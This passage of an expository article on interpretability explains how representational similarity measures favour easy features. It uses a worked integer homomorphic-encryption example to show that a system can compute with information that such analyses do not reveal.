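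The bias doesn't always favour the simplest feature. In images of single objects, ordinary convolutional networks and ResNets both learned colour more easily than shape. Colour explained the most variance in the ordinary networks, but shape explained the most in ResNets. In images with three objects, the properties of one object explained more variance than whether the other two matched. This suggests that similarity scores may be least sensitive to relations. The evidence comes from small networks and artificial images, so the size of the effect in large encoders is uncertain.

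Lampinen and colleagues suggest that image and language models may also agree because different systems converge mainly on the easiest features, which then dominate their activations.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

*Representation biases* uses homomorphic encryption as an extreme case, in which a system computes with information that an observer can't read. Van Dijk and colleagues published a version in 2010 that works with whole numbers. To encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, choose a secret odd number p and calculate

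c = pq + 2r + m

with a random q and a small random r. To decrypt c, divide it by p and check whether the remainder is odd, which means 1, or even, which means 0.

With p = 101, two encryptions of 1 could be 101 × 7 + 2 × 3 + 1 = 714 and 101 × 12 + 2 × 1 + 1 = 1,215. Their sum is 1,929, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 101. Because 10 is even, the sum decrypts to 0, which is (1 + 1) mod 2. Their product is 867,510, which leaves a remainder of 21. Because 21 is odd, the product decrypts to 1, which is 1 × 1. Adding four encrypted inputs in this way would compute the hard feature from the experiment. Secure versions use enormous numbers and an extra step that keeps the remainders from growing too large.

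Someone who saw only 714 and 1,215 would have no reason to think they stand for the same thing. Because q and r are random, the distances between encrypted numbers contain almost no information about their content. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) could therefore find no similarity between an encrypted system and an ordinary one that does the same computation, so a system can use information systematically without representing it in any simple format.

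Analyses of representations give a partial picture, and it is risky to treat that picture as complete. Lampinen and colleagues don't conclude that researchers should stop doing these analyses. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, which suggests that ordinary networks are under pressure to use simpler formats. The features that dominate the activations also affect behaviour, and the networks that looked similar in the experiments did share a computation.

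A measure that ignored variance would give noise as much weight as the features. Interventions help, but researchers usually choose what to intervene on with the same biased methods. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend starting from a full description of what a system can do. If a network reports the hard feature correctly but the main directions of its activations don't explain how, researchers know their analysis is missing something.

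### What a high score licenses

A high score between two image encoders is not evidence of abstraction by itself, since two networks that recorded only the average colour of each image would agree perfectly. Agreement between an image encoder and a language model is better evidence, because captions leave out most of an image's appearance. When this agreement is well above chance, it suggests that both layers group items partly by what the items are. For current models, the evidence supports this for broad categories but much less for finer distinctions. The score doesn't identify which properties the models share. A model may also score low despite representing an abstract property, because that property may contribute little variance.

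A perfect score on any of the three measures doesn't show that a representation transfers across changes in appearance. Rotations and reflections don't change the scores, so photographs and sketches in the crossed layout could score 1 even though a probe trained on the photographs misclassifies every sketch.
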